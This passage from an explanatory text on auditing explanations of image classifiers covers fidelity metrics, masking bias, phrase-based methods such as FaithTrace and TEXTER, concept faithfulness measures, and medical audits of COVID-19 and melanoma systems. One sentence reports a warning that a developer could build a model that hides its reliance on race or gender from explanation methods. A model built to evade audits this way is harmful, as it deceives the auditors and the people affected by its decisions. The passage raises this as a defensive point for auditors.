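Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap treat an explanation as a set of features. An attribution also gives each feature a number, and a tester can check whether the numbers predict what happens to the score. Infidelity measures how wrong the predictions are:

infidelity = average of (*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ* is the attribution and *I* is an edit that the tester draws at random from a chosen set. The product *φ*·*I* is the fall in score that the attribution predicts for that edit, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

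For the score 3*P* + *B* + *W*, the attribution (3, 1, 1) predicts the effect of every removal exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The measure is less reliable when there is backup evidence, because the ranking of attributions can then depend on which edits the tester chooses. With 4·max(*P*, *W*), removing one cue at a time never changes the score, so the attribution (0, 0, 0) has an infidelity of 0 even though it implies that no cue mattered. A more sensible attribution, (2, 0, 2), which splits the credit between plumage and wetland, has an infidelity of 8/3. If the tester adds the joint removal of plumage and wetland as a fourth, equally likely edit, the order reverses, with an infidelity of 4 for (0, 0, 0) and 2 for (2, 0, 2).

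### Why good tests disagree

Infidelity, comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap are three of eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues write in a common form. They sort the eight into three families:

- **Correspondence.** An attribution's numbers should predict the changes in the score, or at least rise and fall with them.
- **Dependence.** Disturbing the reported features should move the score.
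- **Retained support and invariance.** The reported features should keep the score high, or disturbing the other features should leave it unchanged.

Even two criteria from the same family can disagree. For 3*P* + *B* + *W*, the attribution (30, 10, 10) has very high infidelity because every number is ten times too large, but it scores perfectly on a criterion that measures only correlation.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap can contradict each other, and their proof also covers infidelity. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions and use the two features with the highest numbers in each as the reported evidence.

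| Attribution | Reported features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores better than the other on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, but its top two features alone support only 1 of the 20 points. The model isn't unusual either, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

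Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement can't settle such disputes, because each criterion correctly measures a different quantity. Every evaluation involves choosing which edited inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring only that an explanation be faithful doesn't determine any of these choices, so people have to justify them by what the explanation is for.

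The auditor still has to make choices when using the framework. When Shanklin and colleagues applied it to the notices that lenders send to refused applicants, the setting determined only some of these choices. The framework also covers only tests that edit the input, not those that retrain the model. For an audit of coverage, it makes sense to report both comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, since omitted evidence can show up in either one while the other looks perfect.

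### Perfect results from misleading explanations

Some explanations do well on both measures and still mislead. In the table of invented classifiers, {*P*, *W*} has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency gap of 0 whether either cue is enough or the classifier needs both. A reader needs to know which is true to predict how the classifier will treat herons photographed away from water. To find out, we can remove each cue separately. The score stays at 4 if either cue is enough and falls to 0 if the classifier needs both.

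An explanation as large as the input also gets perfect results. If the heat map highlights the whole photograph, keeping only the highlighted part leaves the photograph unchanged, and removing that part erases it all. The random control reveals the problem, because a random selection of the same size would also contain the whole photograph. Comparing the sizes of explanations that meet the same standard also helps. Alkhatib and Lowry's method does this for attributions. On a set of calibration images, it finds how high a cut-off can go while the features above it still preserve the label. For new images, it then uses a cut-off that should lose the label no more often than a rate the user chooses. An attribution method that assigns importance at random may need nearly the whole image to meet that standard.

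If the explanations differ in size and nobody can shrink them, the auditor can test at many sizes. Zheng and colleagues test at 5% intervals, from 5% to 95% of the input, because one explanation can look better at a single size by accident.

The random control does not help when the mask covers more than the feature named in the explanation. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* acknowledges this weakness in its own masking test. "Cat body" and "striped pattern" occupy almost the same pixels, so masking the region for either phrase has almost the same effect, whichever feature the classifier uses.

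In the invented bird classifier, the score is 3*P* + *B* + *W*, so removing only body shape would lower the score by 1, and keeping only body shape would leave a gap of 4 from the full score. But suppose the tester removes body shape by blacking out the whole bird. That also removes the plumage, so comprehensiveness appears to be 4 instead of 1. Keeping only the bird's region also keeps the plumage, so the gap appears to be 1 instead of 4. Body shape, a minor cue, therefore appears to account for most of the decision.

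A black mask that closely follows the bird's edge also has the opposite fault. It leaves a heron-shaped hole, so the outline the tester meant to remove is still in the picture. To test colour and outline separately, the tester has to recolour the bird without changing its outline, then distort the outline without changing the colours, much as Nauta and colleagues did with their prototypes.

### Edited inputs are unlike the training data

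Blacking out part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in most classifiers' training data. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the black patch itself. This objection applies to every test that removes part of an input.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" in general. They measure this bias by comparing how often each label appears with and without masking, and report that it depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

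Keeping only a short explanation means removing nearly everything else, so one would expect this problem to affect the sufficiency gap most. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises it for that measure. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues gave mixed results. They replaced growing shares of heat maps with random noise, so they knew the correct order, with the noisiest map last. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the keep-only test correctly ordered maps from GradCAM, a common method. The removal test put them nearly backwards, with a correlation of 0.81 where −1 would have been ideal. On sensor readings from boilers, the removal test worked well and the keep-only test worked poorly.

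These results depend on the original heat maps being good, since adding noise to a bad map needn't make it worse. The removal test worked almost perfectly on GradCAM maps for another set of photographs, with a correlation of −0.97, so it doesn't always fail. But an auditor can't tell from the measure alone whether it has failed in a given case.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Realistic replacement.** The tester fills the gap with plausible content, sometimes from an image generator, or averages over many fillings. But a generator that sees long legs standing in water may paint the heron's plumage back in, which restores the evidence under test. Filling the gap with values drawn independently of the rest avoids this but, as Alkhatib and Lowry point out, may create unrealistic combinations.
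- **Retraining.** The tester removes the reported evidence from the training images too, and trains a new model on them. Zheng and colleagues object that the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. In their CIFAR-100 test with GradCAM, retraining made the ordering worse, with a correlation of 0.99.
- **Practice on random masks.** Zheng and colleagues instead give the model extra training on randomly masked inputs, so that the masks contain no information from any explanation. They then limit how much the test may remove to what the model saw in that training. This improved the correlation to −0.60.
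- **Partial removal.** *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both measures for text. Instead of deleting words outright, they randomly blank parts of each word's numerical representation, with probabilities that depend on the word's importance score.
- **Correcting the output.** Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and fit a simple linear correction to its scores, so that predictions on masked inputs match the originals. This is cheap, and often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

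An auditor who uses a remedy that involves training is testing a modified model, which may rely more or less on plumage or water than the model in use does. The output correction avoids retraining, but it may conceal some real loss of evidence, because Sridhar and colleagues fit it to reproduce the original prediction even when a random mask happens to hide the tumour.

Random controls partly answer the objection, because removing a random selection of equal size also makes the input unnatural. But scattered missing pixels may disturb a classifier more than one compact hole does, so the control should match the shape of the removed area as well as its size, for example by moving the same mask to another part of the photograph.

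Sridhar and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit the difference between natural and edited inputs to build a model that hides its use of race or gender from explanation methods. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should keep the choice of edits secret until the test.

The auditor should run the tests with at least two kinds of filling and report the results for each. If the score falls when grey replaces the water but not when a realistic lawn does, the grey itself may have caused the fall, so the auditor shouldn't count that fall as evidence that the classifier relied on the wetland.

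## Short phrases that explain an image classifier

One family of explanation methods works inside the classifier and doesn't use masks, so it avoids the problem of visual features that share the same pixels. These methods take the list of numbers that the classifier computes for a photograph, called its features, and look for a phrase that matches them. The phrase "wetland habitat" came from this family. The three main methods can use the same materials but choose the phrase differently, so an auditor can see how each way of choosing affects the explanation.

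### From features to phrases

An ordinary image classifier isn't trained on text, so its features can't be compared directly with a phrase. The methods therefore use CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and an image and a fitting caption get similar lists.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map translates a classifier's features into CLIP's surprisingly well. They ran ImageNet photographs through both models and fitted weights *W* and constants *b* to bring *Wz* + *b*, where *z* is the classifier's features for a photograph, as close as possible to CLIP's features for the same photograph. They chose a linear map so that the translation would change the meaning of the features as little as possible. Between many pairs of models, linear maps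 captured more than 60% of the variation in the target features.

Many classifiers have more features than CLIP, so this translation loses some differences that the classifier registers, and no phrase can describe them however large the concept bank is. When Moayeri and colleagues tested phrases for 28 attributes of animals and vehicles, those for body parts and other components were the most reliable and those for colours the least. The weakness with colours is a problem for birds, which are often identified by the colour of their plumage.

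The original Text-To-Concept had no fixed concept bank. The two later methods are TEXTER, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* introduced in December 2025, and FaithTrace, which Yamauchi and colleagues published in May 2026. Both build a bank of 130 phrases, each one to three words long, for each prediction. Both papers also used this bank for Text-To-Concept when they compared the methods. A language model given only the name of the predicted class supplies 100 of the phrases, and a second model given both the name and the photograph supplies the other 30.

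### Three ways to choose

Text-To-Concept translates the features of the whole photograph and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to them, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It therefore picks a phrase for what is present in the photograph, whether or not that influenced the classifier. For one photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat", it picked "cushions".

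TEXTER tries to isolate the evidence before looking for words:

1. It uses integrated gradients to find the six features that contributed most to the class score.
2. It generates an artificial picture, called a concept image, that activates those six features strongly.
3. It runs the concept image through the classifier, translates the result and picks the most similar phrases.

For the same cat, TEXTER picked "whisker spots". (The features of vision transformers tend to mix several things together, so TEXTER first separates them into a longer list of simpler ones.)

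The concept image is only useful if it preserves what the classifier responded to. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* checks whether the classifier gives the concept image the original label. With the separated features, one transformer gave the original label for 99% of images, compared with 11% without them. But for another classifier, DINO ResNet-50, separating the features reduced the figure from 79% to 48%. Even if every label matched, evidence from features outside the top six could still be missing.

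FaithTrace dispenses with the artificial picture and calculates how each phrase would affect the class score. For a given phrase, it finds the direction *d* in which a small change to the features would increase their similarity to the phrase fastest. It then calculates an influence score:

influence = *s*(*z* + *εd*) − *s*(*z*) ≈ *ε* (∇*s*(*z*) · *d*)

Here *s* is the score for the predicted class, *ε* is a small step, and *d* has length 1. The quantity in brackets on the right is the directional derivative, the slope of the class score in the direction *d*. For example, it measures how quickly the score for "brambling", a kind of finch, would rise if the features became slightly more like "orange mottled plumage". FaithTrace returns the phrases with the steepest positive slopes. For one picture of a brambling, it returned "orange mottled plumage", while the other two methods returned "feeding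 on ground" and "birdseed" because of seeds at the bottom of the picture.

The formula for the direction shows what kind of change FaithTrace considers. Let *t* be CLIP's list of numbers for the phrase and *h* the translated features of the photograph, both scaled to length 1. Then *d* points the same way as

*W*ᵀ(*t* − (*t* · *h*)*h*)

The subtraction removes the part of the phrase that the photograph already matches, leaving only what the phrase would add. A phrase that matched the photograph perfectly would have no direction, and so no influence score.

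### A comparison FaithTrace could not lose

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes, using five classifiers. They call the slope for a chosen phrase its directional score. The table gives the mean directional score for each method's first choice, then the share of photographs where that score was negative. A negative score means that moving towards the phrase would lower the class score. "Random" means a phrase drawn at random from the same bank.

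| Classifier | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.088 (83.0%) | 0.024 (43.8%) | 0.062 (30.9%) | 0.161 (3.7%) |
| ResNet-50 | −0.041 (85.5%) | 0.014 (39.0%) | 0.031 (25.4%) | 0.060 (3.6%) |
| DINO ResNet-50 | −0.598 (76.7%) | 0.328 (35.4%) | 0.460 (29.9%) | 1.425 (2.3%) |
| ViT | −0.014 (62.1%) | 0.024 (42.1%) | 0.056 (27.4%) | 0.138 (0.7%) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | −0.027 (78.7%) | 0.003 (48.7%) | −0.008 (62.5%) | 0.047 (4.2%) |

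FaithTrace has the best figures in every row because it picks the phrase with the highest slope in the bank, and the test measures that same slope. No method that draws on the same bank could have beaten it on any photograph. The last column therefore can't show that FaithTrace's explanations are better than the others by any measure other than slope.

The other columns are more informative, because those methods don't select by slope. Text-To-Concept's first choice would have lowered the class score for between 35% and 49% of photographs, so resemblance to the picture is a poor guide to what supports the label. TEXTER did better on four classifiers but worse on DINO ViT-S/8, where most of its phrases would have lowered the score. FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest slope from a bank of 130, so when its choice has a negative slope, every phrase does. This happened for up to 4.2%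 of photographs, which means the bank contained nothing that supported their labels by this measure. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a finite bank.

They also tested larger changes, moving the features towards and away from each phrase in six steps, from 1% to 32% of the features' overall size. At each step they measured the classifier's confidence in the label relative to the nearest rival label. FaithTrace again did best, which shows that the effect isn't confined to tiny changes. But the test is hardly independent, because it moves the features along the same directions that FaithTrace used to choose its phrases.

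A test that edits the photograph would be more independent. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reports one for TEXTER. The test located the region matching each phrase and gradually restored it to a blank picture. The margins were small. On ResNet-50, the class score averaged 0.490 for TEXTER's phrases, 0.482 for random ones and 0.481 for Text-To-Concept's. Overlapping masks may partly explain this, and Yamauchi and colleagues avoided such a test because of them. Still, none of FaithTrace's reported scores comes from editing a photograph.

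### A steep slope can go with a small share

For one goldfish image, FaithTrace returned "glass aquarium". Yamauchi and colleagues call this "the actual driver of the prediction", but the influence score can't support that description.

Suppose a classifier scores "goldfish" as 2 × (orange colour) + 3 × (aquarium), and a photograph contains 5 units of orange and 1 of aquarium. The colour contributes 10 of the 13 points, but a ranking by slope puts the aquarium first, because its slope is 3 and the colour's is 2. An auditor who wants to know how much of the score an explanation covers needs the contributions, because a slope measures only how much one more unit would add.

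Moayeri and colleagues had already used a measure of the second kind in 2023. They built a classifier that predicts a label from the 28 attributes, and calculated what they call logit shares:

share of concept *i* = *wᵢcᵢ* / Σⱼ|*wⱼcⱼ*|

Here *cᵢ* is the photograph's similarity to the concept and *wᵢ* is the classifier's weight for that concept. In the invented goldfish example, the colour's share would be 77% and the aquarium's 23%. In a real example, the classifier mistook a truck for a ship, and the concept whose share differed most between the two labels was "blue", probably because of the sky. However, these shares describe the new classifier, not the original one that supplied the features.

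FaithTrace's slope can also be high for something that is barely in the photograph. Most classifiers end with a weighted sum of their features, and the weights for a class are the same for every picture, so the photograph affects the slope only through *h* in the formula for the direction. For one bullfrog picture, TEXTER's phrase was "croaking near water". The picture doesn't clearly show any water, but the phrase still had a positive directional score of 0.110. FaithTrace's phrase, "basking on rocks", scored 0.471, and the rocks are visible. That score is good evidence that more rock would push this classifier further towards "bullfrog", but it doesn't show whether the rocks already there mattered more than the frog.

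The same problem affects the jay that a classifier took for a little blue heron. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", with a directional score of 0.059, while the other methods' phrases, "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", had slightly negative scores. Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the background caused the mistake. That may be right, but the positive score means only that adding wetland would make the classifier more likely to see a heron, which could be true of almost any bird photograph. A simple check is to score the same phrase on pictures of jays that the classifier labels correctly. If "wetland habitat" scores equally high there, it describes what the classifier associates with herons and doesn't explain this error.

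The larger changes to the jay's features give another reason for caution. Moving them away from "wetland habitat" reduced confidence in "little blue heron" by a total of 1.03 over the six steps. But moving them away from "bird in motion" reduced it by 0.77, and away from "foraging behavior" by 0.62, although neither phrase supported the label by the slope measure. Much of the 1.03 drop may therefore reflect how sensitive this prediction was to any change.

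### Context phrases are in the bank by design

Both models that fill the bank receive instructions to list features of the object and of its context, "e.g., background, environment, setting". The language model also receives a worked example for a lemur, in which three of the six features are "trees", "branches" and "forest". Including such phrases makes sense because a bank without them could never expose a shortcut. But the appearance of one in an explanation is not a discovery in itself. If 40% of the phrases in the banks describe context, and so do 40% of the chosen phrases, the method has found no special reliance on context.

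The bank also depends on the predicted label. For the misclassified jay, the instructions named the little blue heron, so the language model was likely to propose wetlands without any information about the photograph.

### How to settle the aquarium question

An auditor needs three edited versions of the goldfish photograph: the fish without the aquarium, the aquarium without the fish, and a background with neither. If the empty aquarium gets a higher "goldfish" score than the fish alone, the aquarium influenced the classifier more. This comparison covers both removal and retention, because removing the aquarium is the same edit as keeping only the fish.

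The amount to explain is the difference between the scores of the original picture and the plain background. Suppose the original scores 9, the fish alone 7, the empty aquarium 3 and the plain background 1. The fish then accounts for 6 of the 8 points above the background score, and the aquarium for 2. If the two contributions didn't add up to 8, that would suggest backup or joint evidence.

This test doesn't compare the aquarium with the fish's colour alone, because the fish also has a shape. That comparison matters because the classifiers seem to differ. In an example from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, two ResNets received the explanation "bright orange coloration" for a goldfish, while DINO ViT-S/8 received "glass aquarium". To compare those two cues, the auditor can turn the fish grey inside its aquarium and compare the classifier's score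 with its score for the orange fish outside the aquarium. The whole test should use many goldfish and several replacement backgrounds, and the auditor has to run it on each classifier separately.

### Whether the concepts add up to the scores

In the invented goldfish classifier, anyone can check that the two contributions add up to 13. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) applies a similar check to real classifiers. It studies methods that discover concepts automatically instead of choosing phrases from a list. Each concept is a direction in the classifier's feature space with an importance score, and people work out its meaning from example images.

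Their measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept in the image by its importance for a class and adds up the results:

estimated score for class *i* = Σₖ (importance of concept *k* for class *i*) × (amount of concept *k*)

SURF compares these estimates with the classifier's real scores for every class, not only the predicted one. One version of the error converts the scores to probabilities and measures how much probability the estimate puts on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja insist on a simple sum because the reader of an explanation has to do roughly the same calculation mentally. A test that feeds the concepts through a complicated extra network may recover the right answer in a way no reader could.

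The researchers tried SURF and two older measures on explanations of known quality. The first explanation was exact because they copied its concepts from the classifier's final weights. They then randomized the importance numbers, and finally the concepts as well. ICE and ConceptSHAP, in the table, are earlier explanation methods that came with their own tests.

| Explanation | Same top label, ICE's test | Same top label, ConceptSHAP's test | Same top label, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
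|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importance | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importance and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's test ignores importance, so it gave a perfect result to an explanation whose importance numbers were random. ConceptSHAP's test, which trains an extra network, gave its best result to the completely random explanation. The SURF column for the top label shows that an explanation can reproduce the label 97.5% of the time while getting nearly everything else about the output wrong. An audit that records only whether the label changes can therefore miss a very bad explanation.

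Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods on a classifier of everyday objects, allowing each method five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of concepts with only a few active at once, did best. It reproduced the classifier's top label for 99.2% of images, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE reproduced the label for 98.9% of images, but its error was 0.628. When the task was estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average.

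The importance numbers in some of these methods were arguably never meant as weights in a sum. CRAFT, for example, measures how much of the variation in the output each concept is responsible for. A poor SURF result may then mean that the numbers measure something else, not that they are wrong. But a wrong overall scale can't fully explain the poor results, because Kumar and Ahuja also compared the order of the class scores, ignoring their size, and the correlation was only 0.093 for ICE and 0.366 for the sparse autoencoder.

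A more likely cause is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025), illustrates this with dogs and flowers. The features that flower pictures share may not be the ones the classifier uses to tell flowers from dogs. An explanation built from the shared features can account for a flower's high score but not for a dog's low score. Water may be such a shared feature in pictures of herons.

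Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests altogether, partly because edited features, like edited photographs, may be unrealistic. In the 2025 version, they accept that this problem is less serious in the classifier's last layer, where the score is a weighted sum. That is also the only layer SURF can examine. Neither SURF nor the test that Shi and colleagues ran checks whether a concept has the right name, so an auditor also needs edited photographs.

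### Building the check into the method

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) try to make concepts reproduce the classifier's output from the start. Like ICE and CRAFT, FACE cuts up photographs of one class and rebuilds the features of the pieces as sums of a few recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. The older methods look for patterns that rebuild the features accurately, but even a small error in the features can change the prediction if the classifier is sensitive to it. When given CRAFT's rebuilt features, a classifier recognised only 40% of the train pictures it had originally labelled correctly.

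FACE minimises the sum of two errors:

½‖*A* − *UV*‖² + *λ* KL(*g*(*A*) ‖ *g*(*UV*))

*A* holds the original features, *V* the concepts, and *U* the amount of each concept in each piece. The first term is the error in the features. In the second term, *g* converts features to class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the rebuilt probabilities are from the original ones. *λ* is the weight of this term.

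Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on two classifiers, with 25 concepts per class and about 19,000 correctly labelled images from three datasets. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the divergence was 0.220 for FACE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. They also deleted concepts from the rebuilt features in order of importance and scored the loss of accuracy, with higher scores being better. FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484.

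FACE explicitly minimises the divergence, so its lead on that measure is no more surprising than FaithTrace's lead on slopes. The deletion result is better evidence, but it isn't clear that the new term produced it. In a separate set of ImageNet runs, the divergence stayed at 0.302 for every *λ* from 10⁻²⁵, which is effectively zero, to 10⁻⁵. Raising *λ* to 0.1 increased the divergence to 0.420. The starting point of the search seems to matter much more. For the class "golf", a random start gave a deletion score of 0.39, and the structured start that FACE normally uses gave 0.92. The case for the new term is stronger on a dataset of faces with only four classes, where much larger values of *λ* helped and the divergence was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT.

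Some of FACE's explanations are less intuitive than those of other methods. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For people a classifier had labelled "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the face. Someone could test this conclusion by changing the hair colour in the photographs and leaving the faces unchanged.

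FACE's figures for reproducing the output also measure all 25 concepts together, while a reader may see only the top one or two. The rebuilt features of a rabbit image may preserve the label perfectly, but that doesn't show how much of the score came from the fur.

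## Judging whether the reported evidence is diagnostic

When an explanation cites a context cue or a shape cue, the classifier either relies on that cue or is only slightly influenced by it. Two edits to the input can show which is true, but choosing the edits takes domain knowledge.

### The paired test

Suppose a photograph of a little blue heron has the explanation "wetland habitat". An auditor replaces the wetland with a lawn and leaves the bird unchanged. The auditor then goes back to the original photograph and changes the plumage, leaving the wetland and the bird's outline unchanged. The score for "little blue heron" may or may not fall after each edit, so there are four possible outcomes.

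| New background, same bird | Same background, new plumage | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score holds | The classifier relies on the background. The explanation is right and the classifier is at fault. |
| Score holds | Score falls | The classifier relies on the plumage. The explanation named a minor influence, or none. |
| Score falls | Score falls | The classifier uses both. The sizes of the falls show which matters more. |
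| Score holds | Score holds | Each cue can replace the other, or the classifier uses something else. |

If each edit lowers the score on its own, or neither does, the auditor should also make both edits at once. Suppose the new background lowers the score by 2 points, the new plumage lowers it by 6, and the two together lower it by 8. Then the contributions are separate, and the plumage matters more. If each edit alone lowers the score by 8 points, and both together also lower it by 8, the classifier needs the two cues in combination, and neither is minor. If neither edit alone has any effect but together they lower the score by 8 points, the classifier can rely on either cue when the other is missing. If making both edits doesn't change the score, the classifier is using something that neither edit touched, perhaps the outline or a watermark.

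The test needs a birdwatcher to choose the new plumage. Young little blue herons are white, so a good classifier could rightly keep its answer when the bird is recoloured white, even though this seems an obvious way to remove the diagnostic feature.

For a shape cue such as "long-legged wading bird", the auditor alters the outline instead of the background. The auditor should record the score for "little blue heron" and also the gap between that score and the closest competing label's, because an outline may raise the scores of all herons equally, with only the plumage distinguishing between them.

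The plumage edit is still worth doing when a heat map shows nothing on the plumage. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a large family of attribution methods, the output can be sensitive to a feature even when its importance is zero.

### Side markers on chest X-rays

Medicine has some of the most thorough audits of this kind. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, presents two that he did with colleagues. The earlier one, from the first years of the pandemic, covers classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many research groups had trained these classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

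DeGrave's team recreated this situation with 112,528 X-rays. Most of the positive images came from publications and websites, and most of the negative ones came from a single American hospital. The main network reached an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On images from other hospitals, the AUC was 0.76, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed the same kind of drop.

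The drop showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers (letters that technicians add to show the patient's left or right side). The team then trained image generators to make positive X-rays look negative and negative ones look positive. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Because the generators had learned from the two sets of images and not from the classifiers, their changes showed features that a classifier could use, which might include some that these classifiers ignored.

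To find out what the classifiers did use, the team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The output is in log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%.

| Edit | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 |
| Negative X-ray gets the marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 |

With a cut-off of 50%, neither swap changed the label, so a test that recorded only labels would have shown no effect. But the second swap raised the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one half. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most about five had an effect as large as the marker's. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the log odds by about 6.5, far more than random patches did. Both results also held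 in a random sample of other X-rays.

These edits are the context half of the paired test. The other half would swap the lungs and keep the markers, with a radiologist checking that the result looks like a possible patient. The team did not do this, and its generators changed the lungs along with everything else. The audit therefore shows that the classifiers used the markers but does not measure how much they used the lungs. DeGrave reasonably infers that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance, because half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and some of the rest may come from shortcuts that work at both sets of hospitals, such as the patient's sex or position.

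The team cropped the X-rays to the central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better at new hospitals. DeGrave thinks this is most likely because the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network learns another when one is removed. Performance improved more when the team used positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period. The AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even though this collection was only about a twentieth the size of an earlier one with less closely matched sources.

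Several groups that built COVID-19 classifiers used heat maps to check them for faults. Each group published one to three maps and reported no shortcuts.

### Skin lesions and two dermatologists

The later audit covered five systems that can be used to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two of the five were smartphone apps. Heat maps suit this task badly because colour, texture and pigment pattern all occupy the same patch of skin. DeGrave's team used counterfactual images instead, which are altered versions of a photograph that change the system's prediction. The audit had three steps:

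1. For each system, and for each of two image collections, the team trained a generator to produce a more "benign" and a more "malignant" version of any photograph. They designed the training so that the generator would change a feature only if the change moved the system's output in the intended direction.
2. They discarded pairs that had visible flaws or did not fall on opposite sides of the system's decision threshold.
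3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs, in random order and blinded. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and which features differed.

Across thousands of images, this produced a list of features that doctors have names for. One of the two collections contained dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and the other contained ordinary clinical photographs.

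| Feature | Effect on the systems | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, with one exception | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | Towards melanoma in three systems, on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies by system | In no established guideline, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on clinical ones | Not an established sign, but may indicate where on the body the lesion is |
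| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on clinical photographs | Not an established sign; may reflect shadow, lighting or skin tone |
| Pink tint across the image | Varies by system | Probably an effect of lighting or camera settings |

Darker lesions appeared in most pairs for every system, so all five relied at least partly on a feature dermatologists also use. On dermoscopic images, however, which ModelDerm had never trained on, it treated darker pigmentation as a sign that a lesion was harmless. An explanation that named "pigmentation" for this system would be true and would name a diagnostic feature, but the system used that feature backwards. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of an effect as well as the name of the feature.

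The percentages in such an audit don't measure how much each feature influenced a system's decisions. For one system, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of pairs, but DeGrave explains that this frequency also depends on how many images a feature applies to, how easily the generator can change it, and whether a dermatologist can see the change. The list of features is best used as a set of candidates for further tests.

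The team ran such a test for colour by shifting the tint of 20,260 images and changing nothing else. Pinker images moved one system, DeepDerm, towards "benign", by up to 0.17 on average, and moved Scanoma, one of the apps, towards "malignant". Both directions matched what the dermatologists had recorded. But the team had no reliable way to edit most of the other features separately, so here too the audit tested a context cue (tint) by itself but not a diagnostic one. For the pigment network, for example, the evidence comes only from generated pairs in which several features may change together.

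### When context is a proper ground

A cue outside the lesion can turn out to be diagnostic. Brown spots around a lesion look like a typical shortcut, since no established guideline for melanoma mentions them. But earlier research had suggested that classifiers use surrounding sun damage to recognise some other skin conditions. According to DeGrave, a later study found that looking at this damage helps people diagnose one of those conditions, and that it is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. New medical research can therefore change the verdict on an existing model.

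In some fields, experts already accept context as evidence. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical AI, uses the example of mammography. The most direct reference for judging a heat map is the lesion radiologists have outlined, but the surrounding anatomy is also valuable because people often consider it when making decisions, so a heat map that extends beyond the lesion doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

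An auditor should therefore ask experts to sort the candidate cues before anyone sees the explanations. Three categories are more useful than two: accepted grounds, improper grounds, and unsettled cues. Hospital markers are clearly improper grounds. Brown spots would have been unsettled, and for such cues the experts should say what evidence would settle the question.

### Planting a signal to test the explanation method

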